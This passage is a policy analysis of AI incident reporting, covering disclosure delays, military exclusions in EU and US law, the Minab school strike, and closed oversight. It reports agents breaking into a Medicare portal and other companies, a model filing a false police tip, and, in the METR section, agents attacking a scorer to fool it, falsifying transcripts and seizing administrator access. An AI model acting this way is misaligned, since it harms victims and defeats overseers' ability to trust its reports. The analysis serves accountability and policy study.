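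An independent official should take part in those reviews, because an agency that also breaks foreign codes has a reason to delay disclosure longer. The government's role is already in dispute, as the NSA disputes reports that it asked the companies to pause this research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography. The companies cite Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, to defend continuing the research. The argument is a good reason to look for weaknesses but does not settle when to publish them. Outsiders trust a method because they know experts have attacked it and failed, so they learn little from tests whose results stay inside two companies and the NSA.

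### Attacks that Anthropic published

Four months earlier, Anthropic had published in full an attack on another cryptographic scheme, HAWK. HAWK was a method for *digital signatures*, which prove who sent a message or a piece of software. It was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers normally measure strength in bits, so halving it cuts the work of breaking a key by far more than half. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, while breaking one with 64 bits takes about 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion times fewer.

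HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so criminals had no systems to use the attack on, and keeping the attack secret would have risked the government adopting a weak standard.

The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. If finding the December weaknesses cost a similar amount, other groups could afford to look for them too, and secrecy would gain little time. The companies have not revealed how much finding those weaknesses cost.

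A third case falls between HAWK and the secret findings. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on *lattice cryptography*, the mathematics behind several post-quantum methods, including ML-KEM. These methods are already in use, and Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of British internet traffic. But the attack needs a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists, and the NSA has announced no plans to stop using ML-KEM.

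Anthropic shared the lattice results with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. This gave experts a chance to check the work without delaying publication indefinitely. Two days later, the NSA issued its warning about the secret findings, and many people confused those findings with the lattice results. Whitehouse and the two companies each had to explain that the two were unrelated.

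Publication therefore does not depend only on whether the affected method is deployed. Anthropic published an attack on a widely used method because nobody could carry it out, but withheld other findings that it said were no immediate threat. The difference may be how soon someone could turn the weakness into a real attack, but outsiders cannot check that without the details.

### Delays without a security reason

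In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised, saying it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

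That explanation has nothing to do with security. The Australian government owned the portal and only it could repair the portal, so keeping the breach from officials stopped them from checking for damage or blocking another intruder. If the email described how the agent got in, a public inbox was also a poor place to send it. OpenAI could have told the government's cybersecurity agency at once through a secure channel and agreed to say nothing publicly until the portal was safe. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

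A month later, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised how long it took to detect and report the tip, which was about two months. They had marked it as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, but a more convincing false tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

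There was no security reason to withhold an account of this incident either. Anyone can use a public tip form, so the account would have taught criminals almost nothing. But Anthropic had not noticed the tip for most of that time, so it does not seem to have been hiding it.

| | AI agent acts | Developer finds out | Victim learns | Public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June | About August | September | September |
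| Philadelphia tip | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

The two cases need different remedies. If developers had to notify victims within three days of discovery, Australia would have learned about four weeks sooner. Philadelphia would have learned several days sooner at most, because Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip. Only better monitoring of what its models did on real websites could have shortened that delay. The state deadlines for reporting incidents would have helped neither victim, since nobody was hurt and the laws require reports to officials in the developer's own country.

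Telling the public is a separate decision. Fischer and Presta describe how Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google might reasonably have kept quiet publicly for a few weeks while the companies repaired their systems. If that was the reason, Google could have told the companies immediately, set a publication date with them and kept to it.

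## Incidents in military and intelligence uses of AI

AI incident laws rely on developers knowing when their models have caused harm. When a military or intelligence agency runs a model on its own network, the developer may never find out. Some laws also exclude incidents based on who was using the model, however serious the harm.

### The European exclusion

Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a private company. *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage that guides courts without binding them, justifies this exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is a better framework for regulating AI in war.

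The word "exclusively" matters for products that also have civilian uses. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a port authority, it must follow the Act for that product, but the army's use of it stays outside the Act. If the army then lends its copy to the police to search for a missing child, the Act covers that use.

The exclusion is harder to apply to general-purpose models. It refers to AI *systems*, while the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of *models*, so a developer that sells one model to both the public and a defence ministry still has the duty. Whether the developer must report something that went wrong inside the ministry is unsettled, because the Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system, and the ministry's system is outside the Act. The developer probably does not have to report it, since Article 2 also preserves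 member states' powers over national security.

An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. A police unit that uses AI to look for terrorists could plausibly be protecting either. The analysis also argues that there is a conflict with EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied when Britain made telecoms companies hand data to its intelligence agencies. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer that supplies an intelligence agency, though none has yet.

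### What the state laws exclude

*California SB 53* (2025) binds the developer regardless of who uses the model. It has no general exemption for military use, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government." Legislators added that exclusion by amendment, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

The exemption affects only half of the reportable events: harm from a catastrophic risk and deception that increases catastrophic risk, which both depend on the definition of that term. It does not cover death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with its weights. A developer would therefore probably have to report a model that escapes control on an air base and injures a mechanic, although this is a legal inference and no court has decided the question. New York and Illinois copied California's list of incidents,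 so their rules probably work similarly.

The exemption also covers only *lawful* activity, and a developer with no access to a secret operation cannot judge whether it was lawful.

Two other clauses limit SB 53 more broadly. The law does not apply where federal law overrides it, or to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract could therefore excuse a developer from reporting some or all of an incident.

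### What contractors must report

Companies that work for the Defense Department have reporting duties of their own, most of which are older than the AI laws.

| Source of duty | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard defence contract clause | A cyber incident affecting sensitive defence information, the contractor's system that holds it, or critical support to the military | Defense Department | 72 hours from discovery |
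| Industrial security rules | A cyber incident on a cleared contractor's classified system | Defense Department | Immediately |
| Industrial security rules | Loss or suspected compromise of classified information | The agency that supervises the contractor's security | Promptly, after a first inquiry |
| Industrial security rules | Signs of espionage, sabotage or terrorism | FBI | Promptly |

The contract clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that compromise a system or its information, or that do or could adversely affect them. The definition does not require a human attacker, so an AI agent that left its test environment and reached defence files on a contractor's network would probably count. The clause does not apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf products, which might include an ordinary chatbot subscription.

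These duties protect information and the systems that hold it. If a model gives an officer bad advice but no information or system is compromised, the contractor probably doesn't have to report it under these duties.

### Rules for defence and intelligence agencies

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, signed in October 2024, was the first general policy on AI in national security. A companion framework prohibited certain uses and set out how agencies should protect people's rights, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*.

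Neither document is still in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, which is the most obvious example of such guidance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the Biden memorandum outdated and a burden on AI adoption. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights in practice.

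NSPM-11 ordered officials to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, by 3 September. A classified annex was due by the same date. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include accidental malfunctions as well as attacks, but the published text never uses the term in an instruction. Any duty to report an AI malfunction would therefore have to come from the later policy, the annex or an agency's own rules, and the memorandum does not require officials to publish any of them.

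Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible precaution in wartime, but it means that a developer that discovered a dangerous fault after an incident would need the government's approval before patching the military's copy.

The clearest reporting duty comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which was issued a week later and covers the cybersecurity of national security systems. The NSA director had 60 days to recommend reporting standards, including the threshold for a report. A committee of defence, intelligence, budget and NSA officials then had 60 days to adopt them, and agencies have another 60 to change their own policies. If everyone took the full time, agencies would have until 9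 December 2026. Agencies must report qualifying incidents to the NSA director or to one of three chief information officers, one each for defence, intelligence and the civilian government.

NSPM-12 binds agencies, so a developer does not have to be told about an incident involving its model. Because the memorandum concerns cybersecurity, officials may also decide that a model's mistake is not an incident if the network worked properly.

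Recent defence legislation also concentrates on security. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year requires the Defense Department to develop security standards for the AI it buys and to form a team to assess AI models. Neither provision requires the department to tell a developer when its model fails.

### An injury on a classified network

Suppose a California developer supplies a model that schedules maintenance on a classified Air Force network. In March 2027 the model does not obey a stop command and starts a machine, which breaks a technician's arm. One of the developer's engineers, who has a security clearance, learns about it on the base. No court has ruled on a case like this, so the following analysis is legal inference.

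SB 53 seems to require a report, because loss of control of a model has caused bodily injury. The developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to file California's four-field form.

It is debatable whether the developer has discovered anything yet. California's Civil Code generally treats a company as knowing what its employee knows and ought to tell it. But this engineer ought not to tell colleagues who lack clearances, so the 15 days may not start until the news reaches someone who is allowed to hear it and whose job is to act on it, perhaps the company's security officer or a cleared lawyer. A developer with no such lawyer would then have an excuse for not reporting, which would discourage developers from employing one.

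Federal secrecy law forbids the engineer from giving Cal OES the classified details. The engineer has signed a nondisclosure agreement and could go to prison for revealing defence information in breach of it. Most Cal OES staff lack clearances, and the agency's reporting portal is not secure enough for classified information. SB 53 protects employees who manage these risks when they take serious concerns to a federal authority or the state's attorney general, but a state law cannot authorise a disclosure that federal law prohibits. The engineer should start with the developer's security officer and the Air Force.

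#### Could an unclassified notice work?

The developer could try to satisfy both laws with something like this: "On 3 March 2027, loss of control of one of our models injured a person during a customer's use. It was not internal use. Federal restrictions prevent us from saying more." That would complete all four fields on California's form without mentioning the Air Force.

The Air Force would have to confirm that the notice was unclassified, because the date might reveal a secret exercise or the model's presence on the network might be secret. Even if the notice were unclassified, the developer might need permission to send it. A common clause in defence contracts forbids a company to release unclassified information about the contract to outsiders without permission, and requires it to ask at least ten business days (two weeks) in advance. A developer that asked on the day of discovery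 would have one day left before California's deadline.

If the Air Force objected only to the date, the developer should send the rest, because SB 53 gives way only *to the extent* of a conflict. If the Air Force objected to everything, the contract would probably excuse the developer completely. The hardest case would be if the Air Force did not answer. Filing without permission would breach the contract, so there is arguably a strict conflict until the Air Force answers, but California could reply that a slow answer is not a refusal. The developer should keep a dated record of its request and file as soon as it can.

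A subcontractor would be in a weaker position. If the developer had sold its model to a larger defence company, which then supplied the Air Force, the developer might have no contract with a federal body. It would then have to argue that federal secrecy law overrides SB 53. That argument is likely to succeed for classified details but is less certain to succeed for an unclassified notice.

The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is easier to follow. If the machine could still hurt someone, the base's own police or safety officers would probably count as an appropriate authority, so the warning would not have to leave the base.

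### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Amnesty International reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 120 children. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

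*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Anthropic's Claude was one of the AI models built into Maven.

#### Conflicting accounts

The earliest accounts of the Iranian school strike blamed people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and others familiar with the campaign said that the Revolutionary Guard compound around the school had probably been on a target list that the US had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Claude's role in Maven was to scan and summarise documents. Anonymous officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely"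 to be the cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*.

A later Los Angeles Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share the information.

By autumn, press reports were attributing a larger role in the strike to software. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly blamed old intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

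These accounts may all be true, since software could have recommended a target from an outdated list and a person could have approved it without checking. But most of the accounts rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have wanted to protect their agency or a supplier.

#### What officials and the companies have said

In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a "thorough probe" of the Iran school strike. In June President Trump said the strike was still under investigation and was not "on purpose", Amnesty International USA reported. The military had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still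 had not released them by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, told the BBC that responsibility lies with the military organisations that use Maven, Dataconomy reported.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". In the same interview he said that a human makes the final decision and that he thought the strike had followed this principle. The Next Web rightly objects that Anthropic cannot know whether anyone followed the principle if it does not know how its model was used. According to EconoTimes, the retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final decision. His belief is weaker evidence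 than the unpublished review.

#### What nobody has established

It is not publicly known whether Claude processed any document about the school, or how long the people who approved the strike spent checking it. If Maven did recommend the site, the recommendation may not have changed anything, since the compound was probably already on the target list.

Despite the secrecy, others have published explanations of what happened. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused a fatal targeting error. An AI system wrote that summary. A researcher who counts incidents from such databases could easily record this unproven claim as fact.

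Publishing the review might not settle the matter either. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, asked about an American strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. The military now says it cannot tell whether particular strikes relied on machine learning. If its records for Minab are equally poor, even investigators with full security clearance may be unable to determine what the AI contributed.

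#### Would the reporting laws have applied?

On the public facts, Anthropic probably had no duty to report the strike to California. More than 50 people died, which meets SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. But the duty applies only if the model also did something on the law's list, such as killing without "meaningful human oversight", and the strike was not lawful federal activity. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, so the exemption for lawful activity might not apply. The duty would then depend on whether the human review was meaningful, which Anthropic has no way to find out.

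The contractors' duties would not have helped, because nobody has alleged that anyone broke into a system or leaked information.

### Should these incidents stay outside public schemes?

Supporters of exclusion can point to operational security. If a report disclosed that a model mistakes one kind of vehicle for another, an enemy would learn how to disguise a missile launcher. Even a count of incidents might reveal how widely a military uses AI. State emergency offices are also poorly suited to investigating air strikes.

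Militaries already have ways to hold people responsible. Defense Department policy requires troops, and contractors who accompany them, to report possible violations of the law of war up the chain of command. Officers can face a court-martial, and NSPM-11 keeps commanders accountable for meeting their legal obligations when their units use AI. Congressional committees and inspectors general can see classified material that Cal OES cannot.

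This is a good argument for keeping state officials out of military operations, but a weaker one for keeping developers ignorant of their own models' faults. Military investigators mainly try to establish whether someone broke the law or failed in their duty, which they can do without finding out why a model gave a bad answer. If an officer reasonably relied on a faulty summary, they might clear the officer and leave the model's fault uncorrected.

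Civilians use the same models. Suppose an intelligence agency finds that a model tends to leave out later corrections when it summarises hundreds of files. Nobody has shown that this happened at Minab. The same fault would be just as dangerous in a hospital, where a summary might omit a newly discovered allergy. The developer could look for the fault in its civilian products only if the agency told it about the fault.

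Faster decision-making worsens the problem. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Maven programme, has warned that making more decisions does not help if they are wrong. A fault that appears once in a thousand summaries might never occur at a single hospital, but it could occur several times in an army that approves 13,000 targets in five weeks.

Agencies could tell developers about faults without revealing operations. In this example, the agency would need to say only that the model omits corrections from long collections of documents, without mentioning a place or target. The National Nuclear Security Administration did something similar when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs. The developer could then reproduce the fault with harmless documents, fix it and report any civilian incidents in the usual way. If an enemy could exploit the fault, the agency could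 tell only the developer's cleared staff until a fix was ready.

This would work only if agencies recorded when they used a model and what it produced, which the American military apparently did not do reliably in 2024. NSPM-11 requires agencies to review their AI guidance every year, so at the next review they could add requirements to keep these records and to notify developers.

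## Oversight of reports the public cannot see

If agencies started recording how they use AI models, hardly anyone outside them could check the records. The same is true of the reports that developers send to Cal OES or the White House task force. The first reason to let some outsider check is that developers and agencies can benefit from secrecy even when it protects nobody. A developer would prefer that its customers not read about an incident, and an agency that mishandled the report would prefer that the legislature not read about it.

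Federal rules forbid officials to classify information to hide wrongdoing, but outsiders cannot tell when officials break this rule. A paragraph blacked out to protect an unpatched flaw looks the same as one blacked out to hide three weeks of ignored warnings, and a critic who suspects a cover-up cannot prove it without the text. Because publishing everything would sometimes be dangerous, someone trustworthy has to read the full record on the public's behalf. How urgent that is depends on how often officials keep things secret without good reason.

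### Over-classification

Two people who handled secrets gave high estimates of overclassification, based on impressions rather than counts. In August 2004 Carol Haave, a deputy undersecretary of defence, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classification decisions were excessive. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the 11 September attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified.

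Official reviews have produced better figures on overclassification. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office checked 1,353 of the more than 25,000 records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. It found that 24% should have stayed public and another 12% were doubtful. By 2017 the interagency panel that hears declassification appeals had ruled on roughly 2,800 documents and released more text in about three-quarters of them. Requesters choose which refusals to appeal, and many of the documents were decades old, so the error rate for new classifications is probably lower.

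Most over-classification may come from caution rather than bad faith, because an official can lose a career over a leak but almost never suffers for classifying too much. Where everyone over-classifies, though, an official who does it to hide a mistake is hard to identify.

Defenders of secrecy can cite the same 2006 audit, because the other 64% of the sampled records did contain properly classified information and had been open to the public. Careless release can do more harm than that. In March 2006, under pressure from members of Congress, the US government began posting captured Iraqi documents online. It took the site down in November after The New York Times asked about papers from Iraq's old nuclear programme, which experts said amounted to a basic guide to building an atom bomb. Officials had posted documents in bulk without enough technical review, and an emergency-management office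 that had to publish AI incident reports might also lack the expertise to review them. The evidence therefore supports giving a second reader full access more than it supports release by default.

### Who could read the full record

| Reader | What it may see | Independence | What it can compel | In the AI reporting laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | Classified files, for the congressional intelligence committees | Separate from the executive, but relies on agencies to reveal what exists | Documents and testimony | State agencies may send reports to legislatures but need not |
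| Inspector general | All records of one agency | Works inside the agency; the President can remove many of them | Documents, including from companies | No |
| Judge reading in private | Documents in dispute in a lawsuit | High | Release, if someone sues | Only through general records law |
| Cleared outside expert | Whatever the agency shows | Depends on who appoints and pays | Nothing | No; the EU can appoint outside experts to evaluate models |
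| Independent accident investigator | Evidence about the accident | Separate from company and regulator | Documents and testimony | No |
| Compliance auditor | Unredacted company documents, on the developer's premises if it insists | The developer chooses and pays | Nothing directly, but the law requires access | Illinois, from 2028 |

The two congressional intelligence committees have the strongest legal position. Intelligence agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures, so members do not need to guess what to ask for. Agencies have some room to protect sources and methods. The duty would probably cover an NSA decision to exploit a flaw it learned about from an AI incident report. A developer's account of its own accident is not obviously an intelligence activity, even when the Director of National Intelligence collects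 it, so the committees might have to request those accounts.

State legislators have no comparable right under the AI laws. In Illinois, two offices receive each report, which is a modest check because each can notice if the other does nothing.

Inspectors general probably see more of their own agencies than any other outsider does, but their jobs are not secure. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful because Congress had not received the required notice and reasons, but declined to reinstate anyone. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would give the intelligence community's inspector general new powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). An inspector general could find out why the NSA did not act on a report, but would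 have more difficulty finding out why a developer's test environment failed.

California's nearest equivalent is the State Auditor, who can examine the records of any state agency, including confidential ones. SB 53 does not mention the auditor, but the Legislature would not need a new law to ask for an audit of how Cal OES handles AI reports.

Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act in 1974 to let judges read classified documents in private, though judges usually defer to the agency on national security. A California judge would have little to decide, because the state exempts the whole incident report from disclosure.

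### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best test of outside access so far was by invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two people from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

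They received a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited written reasoning. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers could not access it either. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves.

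The agreement limited the reviewers to seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour. It excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The reviewers were allowed to look back to 26 June, but nearly every transcript they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, which explains why press reports gave different starting dates.

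OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators had to paraphrase some of the rest. According to a statement on the first page, the text notes any other removal that is important to the conclusions. State agencies could likewise have someone who has seen the full text tell the public whether the missing parts matter, without revealing them.

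#### What access changed

The investigators corrected early public reports that the agents had broken in to steal test answers. The transcripts showed that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Locking up the answers would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

More access also improved the findings. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler criterion, any contact with the message board. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, and learned only on the last visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Someone who saw a file assembled by the company only once would still have believed it was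 a project stage.

#### The limits they stated

The three investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long. This was too much for them to read, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the incident. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying but said they might not have noticed if it had. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that scientists do not yet have a reliable way to stop models from misleading the people who investigate them. Any official who reviews a large incident file will have the same problem.

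Some evidence was also missing or open to doubt. Sandbox resets had erased parts of many transcripts, and agents had deliberately falsified small parts of at least 7% of them. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The investigators thought tampering unlikely but could not rule it out.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A reader on the forum LessWrong commented that a report the company can redact is not independent in any sense and that the law should compel access after serious incidents. The first claim goes too far, since the report contains plenty that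 embarrasses OpenAI. The argument for compelled access is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI decided which questions to allow, and honest answers to seven questions could not make up for the ones it excluded.

### Investigations a company cannot refuse

Just before the visits began, METR called for companies to log misbehaviour by their agents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's own work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. GovAI's September brief recommends making independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, including those that occur in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve and better ways to trace an agent to its operator. The gaps in OpenAI's transcripts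 are a good argument for the preservation rule, because an investigator who arrives three weeks later can read only the records that still exist.

The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. It is independent of the aviation regulator and can demand documents and testimony. The airline and manufacturer supply technical help, but the board decides what to ask and writes the report. Federal law bars lawyers from using that report in a suit for damages, so the company risks somewhat less by being candid. An AI version would need a few investigators with security clearances and a rule for when the military or an intelligence agency takes over the investigation. It would also need staff who could understand the evidence without relying on the developer's model, which may be the hardest requirement to meet.

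Illinois instead requires yearly audits starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. To satisfy the bill's opponents, California legislators dropped a plan for audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

An auditor in Illinois must have expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, the reason for it and the state of the developer's internal controls. These rules are better than relying on the developer's own account, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another the following year.

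The audits also don't have to check for unreported incidents. In the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the auditor checks compliance with section 10, which covers safety frameworks and published documents, but the duty to report incidents is in section 15. An auditor could examine whether the developer followed its own plan for identifying and handling incidents, and might come across one it never reported, but nothing requires the auditor to tell the state directly. The legislature could fix this by adding section 15 to the audit.

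### Employees who speak up

Employees can see problems develop between an auditor's annual visits. SB 53 protects only *covered employees*, the staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

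Large developers must also let these employees report concerns internally and anonymously, and update them every month on what the company has done. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can order the employer to stop and to pay the employee's legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. From 2027 the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary of employees' reports. If that summary described several warnings and Cal OES reported no incidents, legislators would have reason to ask why.

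Illinois has similar protections and also lets covered employees use its attorney general's hotline. New York's act has no such protections. California removed contractors from its bill before passing it, so the law leaves out many of the outside specialists who test models.

The catastrophic-risk threshold is the bigger gap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that the company's hacking test could escape and warned the government. The breach that followed fell far short of the threshold, so even an exact prediction of it would not have met SB 53's danger test. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, but there might have been no violation to report before the escape.

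Employees also face pressure that these laws only partly address. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

#### When the evidence is classified

SB 53 protects an employee from their employer but not from a federal prosecutor, so it does not help anyone who wants to give classified evidence to California's attorney general. Federal law provides a separate route for employees and contractors of intelligence agencies, in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998:

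1. The employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. This includes a serious problem or breach of law in an intelligence activity that involves classified information.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and send it to the head of the agency.
3. The agency head has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may approach the committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

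An agency could stall the last step by not sending instructions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a provision that would give inspectors general seven days to provide the instructions.

The third step failed in 2019. An intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from the committees on the advice of the Justice Department, which said the complaint did not meet the legal definition. The committees received it only in late September, after a public dispute. They knew to demand it because the inspector general had told them it existed.

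Many AI failures would not qualify for this route. In the earlier example, the model that injured an Air Force technician was scheduling maintenance, which is not an intelligence activity. The developer's cleared engineer would do better to report the injury to the Defense Department's inspector general. A separate law forbids defence contractors to punish employees who tell that office about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

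#### Employees without clearances

An uncleared employee usually holds no classified information and can use the ordinary routes, but some cases are unclear. Suppose an engineer notices that the company has switched off several safeguards in a version of its model for an unnamed government customer. The code is unclassified, but the reason for the change may be secret. The engineer cannot find out whether describing the change would reveal that reason, and colleagues who know may not be allowed to say.

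Anyone may write to an inspector general, but the law may not protect them from being fired for it. The laws for contractors do not apply if the developer has no federal contract. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover a danger that is still legal. The engineer's safest course is to see a lawyer and then ask an inspector general for a secure way to report, leaving the details out of the first message.

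Congress has considered filling part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal. It would protect AI workers who warn of a serious, clearly identified threat to the public or to national security, even if nobody has broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft, has its own version of these protections.

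None of the three bills was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote on 20 August. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Even Grassley's bill would mainly protect employees from retaliation, which does not give them permission to disclose secrets. An employee with classified evidence would still need a recipient who is allowed to read it.

### When closed oversight fails

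A trusted reader with full access to classified reports may still be unable to change anything. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not say so. The intelligence committee had received the information the law entitled it to, but the public learned that the answer was false only when Edward Snowden leaked documents that June.

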